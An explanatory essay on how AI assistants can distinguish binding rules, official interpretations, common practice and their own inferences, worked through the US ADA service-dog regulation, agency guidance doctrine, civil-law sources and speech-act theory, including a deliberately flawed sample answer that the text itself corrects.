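# How AI Assistants Can Show Which Claims Are Binding Rules, Official Interpretations, Common Practice or Their Own Inference

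## Four kinds of claim in one answer

A claim's authority status is what it rests on and whom it binds. When a user asks an AI assistant about a tenancy, a tax return or a shop's duties to its customers, the answer often mixes claims of different status. One sentence may repeat the text of a law, another may give a government agency's interpretation of it, a third may describe what people usually do, and a fourth may be the assistant's own conclusion about the user's case. If the assistant states them all with equal confidence, the user cannot tell which are legal duties, which are customs and which are guesses.

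The four kinds of claim are these:

- A *binding rule* is a norm that those it covers must follow because a body with the power to make it did so.
- An *official interpretation* is a reading of a rule, published by the body that administers the rule. It may or may not bind anyone.
- *Common practice* is what people or institutions usually do, whether or not a rule requires it.
- An *own inference* is a conclusion the assistant draws itself, for instance by applying a rule to facts the user has described.

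### A service dog at a restaurant door

Suppose a restaurant in the United States does not admit pets, and a customer arrives with a dog that wears no vest. She tells the staff that it is a service dog and helps with her anxiety. The owner asks an AI assistant whether the restaurant may demand to see the dog's papers.

The binding rule is section 36.302(c) of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations (28 CFR 36.302(c)), which the Department of Justice made under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law. It covers "public accommodations", a class of businesses that includes restaurants. Paragraph (c)(6), in the eCFR's *Specific Requirements*, the government's continuously updated online text, forbids these businesses to require documentation, such as proof of certification, training or a licence. Staff may ask the customer two questions: whether she needs the dog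 because of a disability, and what job it has been trained to do. They may not ask about the nature or extent of the disability, and generally they may not ask even the two permitted questions when the dog's job is obvious, such as guiding a blind person. Under paragraph (c)(2), a business may ask a customer to remove a dog that is not housebroken, or one that is out of control if the handler does nothing effective about it. Section 36.302(c) does not mention identifying vests, though paragraph (c)(4) requires, with some exceptions, a harness, leash or other tether to control the dog.

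The official interpretation is the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA*, a list of 37 questions with answers. Most of it restates the regulation in plainer words, but some of it goes further. Under the seventh answer, for example, staff may not require the dog to demonstrate its task, a prohibition that section 36.302(c) does not state. Under the fourth, the restaurant customer's dog qualifies if it is trained to sense an oncoming anxiety attack and take a specific action to avert or lessen it, but not if its mere presence is what comforts her. A notice at the foot of the page states that the Department's guidance documents have "no legally binding effect", but a court may still find such an interpretation persuasive.

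Common practice differs from both documents. Many service dogs wear vests, and many people take the vest as proof. Leighton, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Obstacles to inclusion and threats to civil rights*, reviewed 43 articles on the social experiences of people with service dogs and found that self-appointed enforcers look for a vest and other visible signs, although no US law requires identifying equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is that Chihuahua a real service dog?* reported in 2019 that there is no national registry and that vests and laminated cards are easy to get online. The Justice Department's list of answers says that registration documents from online sellers convey no rights under the ADA.

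The public is poorly informed about this. A 2017 online survey by Schoenfeld-Tacher, Hellyer and colleagues, reported in *Public Perceptions of Service Dogs, Emotional Support Dogs, and Therapy Dogs*, drew 284 usable responses from US adults who owned no such dog. Only 28.5% answered correctly when asked whether one may ask to see an identification card or certificate. Three quarters of the sample had a college degree, so a lack of schooling probably does not explain the result. For *The Working Public's Perceptions of Service Dogs*, Dial interviewed people in Kentucky who had dealt with service dogs at work and also found confusion, including about uniforms and certification.

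The last kind of claim is the assistant's own inference about this particular dog, which neither the regulation nor the Department's answers mention. The assistant has to apply the legal test to what the customer said, but "helps with my anxiety" fits both of the Department's descriptions, so it does not settle the matter.

### The answer written twice

In a uniform voice, the assistant's answer might run like this:

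> You can't ask for papers. You can ask whether the dog is required because of a disability and what work or task it has been trained to perform, but you can't ask for a demonstration. Service dogs wear a vest or an ID tag. A dog that only provides comfort is not a service dog. This one has no vest and is there for anxiety, so you can apply your no-pets policy.

Most of these sentences have some basis. "Service dogs wear a vest" is a passable generalisation, but coming straight after two sentences of law, it reads as another requirement. This is overstated status, wording that gives a claim more authority than it has. The final sentence is worse because it states a guess about one animal as if it were a ruling. An owner who relied on it could turn the customer away without asking what the dog does, and if the dog is trained to interrupt panic attacks, the refusal would break federal law.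 The owner might also tell the staff to look for vests from then on.

Restaurants have made these mistakes without AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of North Dakota reported in *U.S. Attorney's Office Reaches ADA Settlement with Bennigan's Restaurant* that an employee in Mandan told a veteran that a service dog needed documentation. The restaurant paid $1,000 in damages and agreed to train its staff. *Richmond Restaurant Settles ADA Complaint*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Kentucky, describes a similar complaint settled in 2020. The Alaska State Commission for Human Rights' *No Service Animal Vest, No Service* (2025) describes a business that confirmed refusing a customer because her dog was not identifiable as a service animal and she had no papers for it. The business also accused her of threatening its staff, which she denied, and the Commission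 referred the case for a hearing. Refusals in general are common. Leighton and colleagues pooled ten studies in which 102 of 276 participants reported being denied access or service, though the studies were small and some recorded refusals only when a participant happened to mention one.

The same answer, with the status of each claim left visible, could read:

> No. Since March 2011, a federal regulation, 28 CFR 36.302(c)(6), has forbidden restaurants anywhere in the US to require papers for a service dog. Unless the dog's job is obvious, you may ask two things: whether it is required because of a disability, and what work or task it has been trained to perform. The Justice Department's guidance adds that you may not make the dog demonstrate the task. That guidance is not binding, but the Department enforces the regulation, so I would follow it. Many service dogs wear vests, but no federal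 rule requires one and anyone can buy one, so a missing vest means very little. I can't tell from your description whether this dog qualifies. It would if it has been trained to respond to an anxiety attack, but not if it only provides comfort by being there. I would ask what it has been trained to do before deciding. Your state may also protect animals that federal law does not.

This version shows the status of each claim through ordinary wording ("a regulation forbids", "guidance adds", "many dogs wear", "I can't tell"), without labels, colours or footnotes. It is more than twice as long, which is a drawback for an owner with a customer waiting at the door. But the owner learns from the extra words that a lawyer could contest the point about demonstrations and would fail on the point about papers, and that the only open question is one of fact, which the customer can answer.

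### What status is made of

The description "binding" is incomplete without who issued the rule, whom it binds, where it applies and when it is in force. An answer can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

The Department of Justice issued both the regulation and the list of answers, so a user can't tell from the phrase "the Justice Department says" which of the two an assistant means. For the regulation, but not the list, the department published a draft in 2008, took comments from the public and replied to them before adopting the final text.

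Different organizations must follow different rules. A restaurant may not ask the customer for documentation, but an airline may. Leighton and colleagues explain that the Air Carrier Access Act, a separate statute, allows airlines to require documentation and to require it at least 48 hours before travel. Religious institutions are exempt from the ADA.

The rules also depend on the state, because states add their own. Some protect dogs still in training, which the ADA does not. According to Leighton and colleagues, 33 states had banned passing off a pet as a service animal by 2022. But states can't add whatever rules they like. The Department of Justice's *Service Animals* notes that state and local governments may offer voluntary registration but cannot require it.

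The present federal text took effect on March 15, 2011, according to the ADA National Network's *Service Animals*. It may change, because the Department has given notice that it will review the whole of Part 36, with the timetable "To Be Determined", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The rules on air travel have already changed. In 2017, Schoenfeld-Tacher and colleagues described airline rules that covered emotional support dogs, but airlines may now treat such dogs as pets. An assistant that repeated the 2017 account would correctly describe a rule that is no longer binding.

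### Truth, confidence and citation

A claim's status is easy to confuse with its truth, and the two permitted questions show the difference. The Department first set them out in guidance published in 1996 and 1999 and later wrote them into the regulation, according to its commentary on the 2010 rule (a private website reprints the relevant part as the Department of Justice's *Section 36.302(c) Service Animals*). Someone who told a restaurant owner that federal policy allowed those questions and no demand for a certificate would have been right in both 2005 and 2015, but between those years the claim changed from an official interpretation to a binding rule.

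An assistant's confidence in a claim is separate from whether the claim is binding. Suppose a customer leans on a cane while her dog walks pressed against her leg. The regulation generally bars questions when it is "readily apparent" that the dog is helping with a disability, and its examples include a dog that provides stability or balance. An assistant might reasonably put the chance that this dog's help is readily apparent at 60%. That doubt is about whether the rule applies, and the rule is still fully binding. An assistant can also be practically certain that websites sell service-dog vests, but that certainty creates no duty for anybody.

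A citation does not show a claim's status either, even if it is to the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department's commentary on the 2010 changes is in the Code as Appendix A to Part 36, titled *Guidance on Revisions to ADA Regulation on Nondiscrimination* (Department of Justice, 2011). It says that if a dog misbehaves because somebody taunted or pinched it, the business "must give the handler a reasonable opportunity" to regain control. An assistant could quote that sentence, including the word "must", and cite 28 CFR Part 36, Appendix A. The citation would be accurate but would look like a citation to the regulation, even though the appendix's opening note identifies its contents as guidance.

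### Why the four kinds are not a ladder

The four kinds of claim do not fit on a single scale from binding rules at the top to the assistant's inferences at the bottom, because the categories measure different things. "Binding" describes a claim's force, "official" its author, "common" its frequency, and "inference" how the speaker arrived at it. A claim can therefore rank high on one of these measures and low on another, or change its standing for one person and nobody else.

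Contracts often turn practices into obligations. Section 36.302(c) does not require restaurants to put up a sign welcoming service animals, and for most of them a sign is optional. Bennigan's of Mandan has to display one because it agreed to in its settlement. Vests can work the same way. The National Federation of the Blind's *Fake Service Dogs* quotes an older standard of Assistance Dogs International, an association of training programmes, under which a client's dog must wear a cape, harness or similar item with a clear logo in public. A handler who accepts such terms has a duty to the programme to use the vest, but a restaurant gains no right to demand it. The same will hold for the shared digital card that the association and its guide-dog counterpart adopted for their members' graduates, announced in Assistance Dogs International's *New joint digital ID card tackles growing challenges*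 (2025).

A practice can also become law for everyone. When the Department proposed letting service dogs go wherever customers go, commenters replied that most businesses already accepted this. The Department added a slightly modified version of the proposal to the regulation as paragraph (c)(7).

An assistant's own inference can be more certain than an official interpretation. Paragraph (c)(8) forbids a surcharge on a customer with a service animal, even where people with pets pay one. If a café admits pets and charges each owner $10, the assistant can infer that the café may not charge that customer the $10. No agency has published a view on this café, but the inference is about as safe as legal conclusions get. The Department's reading that staff may not require a demonstration is less certain. It is sensible, because the regulation permits two inquiries and a demonstration is neither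 of them. But the text does not mention demonstrations, a court could disagree, and the Department reserves the right to withdraw its guidance at any time. An assistant that always hedged its own inferences and always stated official interpretations flatly would express more doubt about the more certain of these two claims.

### How a language model produces an answer

These assistants run on language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. After the initial training, developers train the model further, using examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds helpfully and does not merely continue the user's sentence.

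The model stores what it learns in training as adjustments to billions of numbers, not as a file of documents with their dates and issuers attached. The regulation, the Department's answers, a vest seller's advertisement and a decade of forum arguments about fake service dogs have all shaped the same numbers. The model can often name the right source for a claim, but it generates the name by the same process as the rest of the sentence. Nothing in that process restricts "must" to claims backed by a binding rule. How often models get this wrong has to be measured.

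Many assistants use retrieval, in which other software searches the web or a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in front of the user's question. The model then predicts its answer from both. This helps a good deal with status, since the model can copy the current text of paragraph (c)(6) and its section number. It does not solve the problem, because search software often fetches documents in pieces. In the Department's list of answers, the notice about binding effect comes after the thirty-seventh answer, so a search that returns only the seventh will include the ban on demonstrations but not the notice. The private reprint of the Department's commentary carries the title of the regulation and the heading "Section 36.302(c) Service Animals", and a model that received a paragraph from the middle of it could easily present the commentary as the rule.

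Retrieved pages also contain mistakes. The Alaska commission's summary of its case tells businesses that they may ask "whether the person has a disability", but the federal regulation allows them to ask whether the dog is required because of a disability. A model that copied the summary and linked to the official state website would still give the restaurant owner the wrong question to ask.

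## How law ranks rules, interpretations and practice

Law relies on the source of a claim more than most fields do. A chemist who doubts a published result can repeat the experiment, but a trial judge who doubts a higher court's ruling generally has to apply it. *Authority and Authorities* (Schauer, 2008) explains the difference using what legal philosophers call content-independent reasons, which depend on who gave an order rather than on what it says. A child who tidies a room because a parent said "Because I said so!" is acting on such a reason and need not agree with the order. Someone who eats spinach because it is healthy, by contrast, has a good reason only if spinach really is healthy.

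Courts often have to follow a rule because of its source, whether or not they agree with it. In 1916 New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that a carmaker could be liable to a customer who had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, chose that rule because he thought it was the best one. Lower courts in New York then had to apply it, whatever they thought of it, because the higher court had adopted it. Schauer quotes a federal judge who complained in 1997 of having to follow a Supreme Court opinion he considered "inimical to the Constitution".

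Whether a claim is binding doesn't depend on how well it is argued, so an AI assistant can't work out a text's status from how convincing the text is.

### Binding and persuasive sources

Whether a ruling binds depends on which court made it and which court is considering it. Schauer gives the example of a judge on the federal trial court in Manhattan, the Southern District of New York. On a question of federal law, that judge must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for the region. The judge may ignore the neighboring Third Circuit, the federal trial court in Brooklyn and even New York's highest court.

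Whether a precedent is binding also depends on time. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) works through an example based on the civil courts of England and Wales, in which the High Court must decide a new case that resembles six earlier ones with conflicting outcomes. Two of the six are not binding because they were decided by county courts, whose decisions bind no other court. Another is not binding because the UK Supreme Court, which is free to depart from its own decisions, later overruled it. If the remaining three still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. All six have facts similar to the new case, so a search tool that ranked cases only by similarity could return the overruled one near the top.

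Even a court with binding authority binds others only through its holding, its answer to the legal question it had to settle to decide the case. Lawyers call its other remarks dicta. Suppose an appeals court decides that a restaurant broke federal law by demanding a service dog's papers, and adds that a theatre would also break the law by asking to see the dog perform its task. The trial courts below must follow the ruling about papers but may disregard the remark about the theatre, although a lawyer would still quote it to them. Judges often disagree about how broadly to read an earlier holding.

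Dicta are persuasive authority, meaning that a court may follow them but need not. So are rulings from other regions or countries, and secondary sources such as textbooks and law review articles. Schauer thinks the term "persuasive authority" contradicts itself. A judge who is persuaded by the reasoning in a foreign judgment is not relying on its authority, and one who follows it because of who wrote it does not need persuading. He suspects that judges mostly do the latter, since their opinions so often cite the "weight of judicial opinion" or what "most courts have held", but he considers an actual count impractical. He would call these sources optional. *Reasoning with persuasive precedent* (2017), a critical review of his account, credits him with some important points but does not accept all of it. "Optional" is the more useful word for an assistant, because it makes clear to a user that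 a court could ignore the source entirely.

### From statute to policy statement

US federal agencies produce most of the rules and interpretations that people ask about, and the service-dog example contains nearly every kind. The statute, here the ADA, ranks just below the Constitution.

The legislative rule ranks next. An agency makes it using power delegated by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the usual steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) summarises. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments. It then publishes the final rule, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This procedure, known as notice and comment, produced 28 CFR 36.302(c). A legislative rule binds both the public and the agency until the agency changes it or a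 court sets it aside.

An interpretive rule is an agency's statement of what a statute or regulation means, such as the Justice Department's answer that staff may not make a dog demonstrate its task. A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its discretion. For example, the Department might announce that it will investigate complaints against hospitals before those against cafés. Both are guidance, and the Act exempts them from notice and comment.

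Guidance goes by many names, including circular, bulletin, memo, fact sheet and FAQ. Nobody knows how much of it exists. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* cites estimates that an agency's guidance fills twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026), from a group that opposes making rules through guidance, puts the number of federal guidance materials at more than 73,000 in autumn 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022.

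Lawyers agree that policy statements are not supposed to bind, but they disagree about interpretive rules. According to Parrillo, some courts require agencies to stay open to exceptions, but more courts let an agency follow its interpretation as rigidly as a legislative rule, on the theory that the interpretation only spells out what the underlying law already requires. Levin (2018), in *Rulemaking and the Guidance Exemption*, proposes ending the confusion by testing both kinds of guidance in much the same way.

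### How courts tell them apart

An agency could avoid notice and comment by calling its rules guidance, so courts do not simply accept the label. The Supreme Court has not said how to distinguish binding rules from guidance, and the appeals courts have adopted various tests, as Ben Zur describes in *Differentiating Legislative from Nonlegislative Rules*.

In *American Mining Congress v. MSHA* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, set out an influential test for whether a supposed interpretive rule is really a legislative rule. The court asked whether the agency could enforce the duty without the document that states it. If not, the document creates the duty and is a legislative rule. It also considered whether the agency had invoked its power to legislate, amended an earlier legislative rule or published the document in the Code of Federal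 Regulations. The court soon gave publication in the Code less weight, which was sensible because the Code also contains commentary, such as the Justice Department's on service dogs.

When an agency calls a document a policy statement, courts ask whether it imposes obligations immediately and whether officials remain genuinely free to decide a case differently. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two D.C. Circuit decisions that illustrate these questions, although the immediate issue in both was whether the court could review the document at all. In one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told its staff to recommend certain limits in mining permits. The court declined to review that guidance because companies did not have to obey it, state authorities could ignore it and the EPA could not base an enforcement action on it. In the other, EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution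 included a standard disclaimer that it was not binding. The court reviewed it anyway because state authorities had to correct weak monitoring requirements by writing new terms into companies' permits.

Judges find these questions hard. In the mining case, Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused". Parrillo found that courts rely mainly on whether a document uses mandatory words such as "shall", and seldom investigate how officials apply it. Aware of this, officials at several agencies told him that they deliberately keep mandatory language out of their guidance, and a former EPA enforcement director said that a disclaimer would usually satisfy a court.

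Wording does not reliably separate guidance from rules, so software would struggle to sort the two by counting words. In *How Binding Is Administrative Guidance?* (2025), Haim identified the verbal cues that courts treat as signs of binding or nonbinding force and measured them in nearly 70,000 guidance documents that three federal agencies issued between 1970 and 2022. The language of guidance grew markedly more assertive over those decades, and by this measure guidance was nearly as binding as legislative rules. Haim also found no substantial difference between guidance that courts had set aside as too binding and guidance they had upheld.

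The finding of near parity is less secure than the rest, because Haim (2023), in *Binding Language in Administrative Guidance Documents*, had earlier found less binding language in guidance than in rules, though with the same rise over time. Both studies measure language, and some mandatory language in guidance is proper. A 2007 White House bulletin told agencies to avoid it except when describing what a statute or regulation already requires, so a "must" in guidance may accurately report binding law. The studies do establish that "must" is a poor sign of status in the documents an assistant is likely to retrieve. Haim recommends that courts stop parsing the text and ask only whether the agency followed the required procedure. An assistant could often check that too, since the Federal Register records it.

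### How much weight an agency's reading carries

After a court decides that a document is an interpretation, it must decide how much weight to give the agency's view. Most of the law on this comes from four Supreme Court cases.

*Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) concerned overtime pay for workers who stayed at a meat-packing plant overnight in case of fire. A federal official had published his view of when such waiting counts as work. The Court held that courts need not adopt such a view, but should respect it according to how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The view has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Skidmore weight doesn't fit neatly into Schauer's division because it depends both on content, through the soundness of the reasoning, and on facts about the source, such as the agency's experience and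 consistency.

An agency's official interpretation of a regulation does not have the force of law, and the agency can reverse it without notice and comment while the regulation stays the same. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime, and in 2010 it announced that they were, both times without taking comments. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), reasoning that an agency that may issue an interpretive rule without taking comments may also change it that way.

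The leading U.S. case on an agency's interpretation of its own regulation is the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A veteran disputing the start date of his disability benefits asked the Court to abandon Auer deference, under which judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. The Court kept the doctrine but restricted it. A judge must first use every ordinary tool of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, official, within its expertise and the product of considered judgment. Five justices joined the parts of Justice Kagan's opinion that set these limits, but only four joined her defence of the doctrine's rationale, so only some parts of the opinion bind lower courts.

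*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, a case that for forty years had led courts to accept agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) places this change first among recent developments in the field. Judges must now interpret statutes themselves. They may still give the agency's view Skidmore respect, and where Congress has left a choice to the agency, they check that the agency stayed within its limits. The Court did not reopen earlier decisions that had upheld agency actions under *Chevron*. An assistant that retrieves an older source can easily get this wrong. For example, the Congressional Research Service's 2021 guide describes *Chevron* as current law, which was correct when the guide was published.

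The Justice Department's answer about demonstrations interprets a regulation, so *Kisor* would govern a restaurant's challenge to it. The judge might find the regulation clear and decide the case without considering the Department's view. If the judge found it ambiguous, the Department would have to show that a list of frequently asked questions with a disclaimer at the bottom is its considered official position. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2021 that courts had apparently not, at least expressly, given guidance *Kisor* deference since that decision. The answer is more likely to receive *Skidmore* respect, which an assistant could fairly describe as "a court may find this persuasive."

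### Why "nonbinding" can mislead

Most guidance is nonbinding, but it isn't safe to ignore, partly because it repeats a good deal of binding law, such as the ban on demanding a service dog's papers. People easily misread "nonbinding" as "safe to ignore".

Guidance may also bind the officials who apply it. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* argues that guidance must bind an agency's staff to some extent if it is to help managers supervise them, although some courts have held that it cannot bind even junior officials. A statute requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ensure that its employees do not depart from guidance without a good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

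The best evidence on how companies respond comes from Parrillo, who interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Of these, 26% worked in agencies, 48% in industry and 19% in unions and other non-governmental organisations. Among the 100 who did not work for an agency, 58 once had. He began with a well-connected group and asked each person who else knew the subject. This works well for learning how a system operates, but it can't show what share of companies feel pressure, because his interviewees were not a random sample.

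His interviewees described four sources of pressure:

- Some companies need an agency's approval, such as a permit, before they can act. A refusal or delay may cost far more than following the guidance.
- Heavily regulated firms expect to break some rule sooner or later, so they follow guidance to build up goodwill with the regulator.
- Compliance officers inside a company have careers and training that favour good relations with the agency.
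- Fighting an enforcement action can be ruinous even for a company that would win.

Companies were more willing to disregard guidance where these pressures were weak, as they were, for example, for most employers under workplace safety law and most businesses under the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules.

A company can ask the agency for an exception, but agencies often refuse, usually not out of bad faith, according to Parrillo. An exception for one company angers its competitors, looks like favouritism and invites more requests, each of which takes staff time to evaluate. He recommends that agencies explain every exception in writing and then offer it to everyone in the same position, but admits that this takes a lot of resources.

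The practical force of guidance therefore varies with the user. A restaurant doesn't need federal approval to admit a dog, and the Justice Department doesn't inspect it, so the main risk it faces is a complaint. If a drug company is awaiting FDA approval, however, an assistant that told it "this guidance is nonbinding, so you needn't follow it" would be right about the legal status, but the advice would be terrible. A better answer would be: "The law doesn't require this, but the FDA expects it, and departing from it without asking first could delay your approval."

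### When practice acquires legal force

A practice does not become binding just because it is common. As de Martim (2026) points out in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a norm can be common in a collection of texts without being valid, because validity depends on acts the legal system recognises.

Legal systems do recognise some practices, however. Under section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for commercial dealings, a practice counts as a "usage of trade" if people in the trade observe it regularly enough that the parties can expect it to apply to their deal. It then helps determine what their contract means, although the contract's express terms prevail if the two cannot be reconciled. In *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co.* (1932), a classic case that predates the Code, a buyer of horse-meat scraps claimed a discount because some of the shipment contained slightly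 less than the 50% protein specified in the contract. The seller replied that in this trade 49.5% counted as 50%, and the Oregon Supreme Court held that he was entitled to prove it. An assistant that read only the contract would have missed this defence and told the buyer he was owed the discount.

Courts also use common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but following it is not a complete defence. In *The T. J. Hooper*, another case from 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court said that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires.

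Under international law's stricter test, a practice becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe they are legally obliged to. By that standard, even universal use of service dog vests would not create a legal rule if handlers used them only out of habit or convenience.

### Civil-law countries and the European Union

The categories differ between legal systems. Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Latin America, base their law on comprehensive written codes. Article 1 of the Spanish Civil Code lists the sources of law in order: statute, custom and general principles. Custom applies only where no statute does, and whoever relies on it must prove it. Court decisions are not on the list. However, Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a consistent line of rulings from higher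 courts, known as *jurisprudence constante*, is highly persuasive in civil-law systems even though no formal rule makes it binding. An assistant that calls a court decision binding may therefore be right about England but overstate the decision's force in Spain.

In France, an official interpretation of tax law can in effect bind the tax administration but not the taxpayer. Article L. 80 A of the tax procedure code protects taxpayers who followed the administration's published reading of a tax law, even if that reading was mistaken, but taxpayers may also argue for a different one.

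The word "regulation" means different things in US and European Union law. In the United States, a regulation is an agency's rule and ranks below a statute, while an EU regulation is a binding act that applies directly in every member state, and many of the best known are full legislation. An EU directive binds member states to achieve a result, and people usually encounter it through the national law that implements it. EU recommendations have no binding force, but in *Grimaldi* (1989) the Court of Justice held that national courts must take them into consideration, so neither "binding" nor "optional" describes them well.

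European Commission guidance raises many of the same problems as US guidance. Van Dam (2020), in *Guidance documents of the European Commission in the Dutch legal order*, distinguishes four views of its binding force and finds that Dutch courts sometimes reinforce the guidance's role and sometimes play it down. A research note from the Court of Justice of the European Union compares eight national systems, including those of France and Germany. Their courts sometimes hear challenges to formally nonbinding documents that resemble binding administrative measures. Some EU guidance is not based on any binding rule. *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice* raises the question of whether such guidance could ever lawfully restrict a fundamental right, since a restriction must be "prescribed by law".

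### When the status itself is in dispute

Sometimes it is unsettled whether a document is binding. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security issued a memorandum that would have let certain parents of US citizens and permanent residents apply for temporary protection from deportation. The government called it a policy statement, but Texas and other states argued that it was a rule that needed notice and comment. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit kept the programme on hold, finding that the states were likely to win. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2016, which left that decision in place without creating a national precedent. An accurate summary at the time was: "The government says this is nonbinding policy, but a federal appeals court has found that it probably needed notice and comment, and the programme is on hold." Calling the memo illegal would have overstated the result, and calling it nonbinding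 guidance would have repeated the government's argument.

An assistant could make a similar mistake about a 2026 case. *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules* (Birle, June 8, 2026) reported that the justices had thrown out a judgment upholding efficiency rules for gas appliances. The challengers had asked whether, despite *Loper Bright*, a court may still defer to an agency that applies a statute to undisputed facts. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026), the government's lawyer conceded an error, and the Court sent the case back for the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Court did not answer the challengers' question or strike down the rules. An assistant should say that the Supreme Court "set aside the ruling that upheld these rules and ordered the D.C. Circuit to reconsider", and then check what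 the D.C. Circuit has done since.

Status can also differ by place. The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines for federal judges and commentary on what they mean. After *Kisor*, the Third Circuit held that judges should defer to the commentary only where a guideline is genuinely ambiguous, while the Fourth Circuit continued to treat it as authoritative unless it plainly conflicts with the guideline. The dispute has reached the Supreme Court. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch worried a ruling for deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions, though his colleagues seemed less concerned. A defendant who asks whether a commentary note binds the judge needs an answer that names the court: "In the Fourth Circuit, judges have had to follow this note unless it contradicts the guideline, but other appeals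 courts disagree and the Supreme Court has taken up the question, so it's worth checking for a newer ruling."

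## What a speaker does when stating a rule

Suppose five people each tell a restaurant owner, "You must not ask for papers," meaning documentation for a service dog. An official adopting a regulation would create a duty by saying this, while a journalist would report one. A Justice Department lawyer would be interpreting the regulation, because it forbids restaurants to *require* documentation and the Department's published answers extend the ban to requesting it. A friend would be giving advice. A defence lawyer who had watched similar complaints might mean only that asking would bring an investigation. Speech-act theory, the study of what people do by saying things, explains why the owner can't tell from the words alone what each speaker is doing.

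### Saying that makes it so

Austin (1962), in *How To Do Things with Words*, drew attention to utterances that look like statements but don't describe anything. He called them performatives. In the right circumstances, a person who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against it is naming the ship, not reporting that it is being named. Performatives are neither true nor false, but they misfire, meaning that they have no effect, if there is no accepted procedure or the speaker isn't entitled to use it. Austin imagines walking up to a ship, breaking the bottle and declaring that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship does not get that name, because nobody had appointed him to name it. Insincerity is a different fault, since someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised.

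Rules work the same way. A referee who says "You're off-side" makes a ruling, while a spectator who shouts the same words only gives an opinion. An AI assistant is normally in the spectator's position. If it writes "Every restaurant must post a sign welcoming service dogs", it doesn't impose that duty on any restaurant. But a reader will find this harder to notice than the failed ship-naming, because real rules are stated in the same kind of sentence.

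The right to make a rule also depends on the audience. The restaurant's owner can't make federal law, but she can make a house rule by telling her staff, "You must not ask for papers." If an assistant drafts the staff handbook, what it writes becomes a rule only when the owner adopts it.

Austin looked for a mark of grammar or vocabulary that would identify performatives and found no single one. A judge can convict with "I find you guilty" or just "Guilty". The longer formula makes the act explicit, which means it clarifies how to take the words. Austin distinguishes this from precision, which clarifies what someone is saying. An answer can therefore quote a rule exactly and still leave the reader unsure whether it is law or advice. Austin adds that a signature helps in writing, because written words "are not tethered to their origin" as spoken ones are. This problem is acute in an assistant's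 answer, where unsigned sentences may derive from a legislature, an agency and a vest seller.

### The office behind the words

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, three of which matter most here. Assertions, which he calls representatives, commit the speaker to something being true. Directives try to get the hearer to do something. Declarations bring about what they describe, as "You're fired" does. The other two are commissives, such as promises, and expressives, such as apologies.

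An assertion is meant to match the facts, while a directive is meant to make people's conduct match it. Searle illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the shopper's list said "bacon" and he bought pork chops, changing the list wouldn't fix his mistake. A regulation is like the shopper's list, so a restaurant that breaks it by demanding papers has to change its conduct. An assistant's account of the regulation is like the detective's list, so if it differs from the regulation, the account is wrong.

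Anyone who speaks the language can state that it is raining, but declarations such as declaring war or excommunicating somebody usually require the speaker to hold a position in an institution. Searle treats making a law as both a declaration and a directive, because it turns the content into law and tells people what to do. An assistant normally lacks the position to do this. Wording such as "you absolutely must" makes its sentence stronger but doesn't give it authority. Similarly, a general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks the general is making a suggestion, however strongly he puts it.

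Advice is harder to classify. "I advise you to leave" is a directive, but "Passengers are hereby advised that the train will be late" gives information. A business owner who reads "Businesses are advised not to ask for papers" could take it as a recommendation or as notice of a legal duty.

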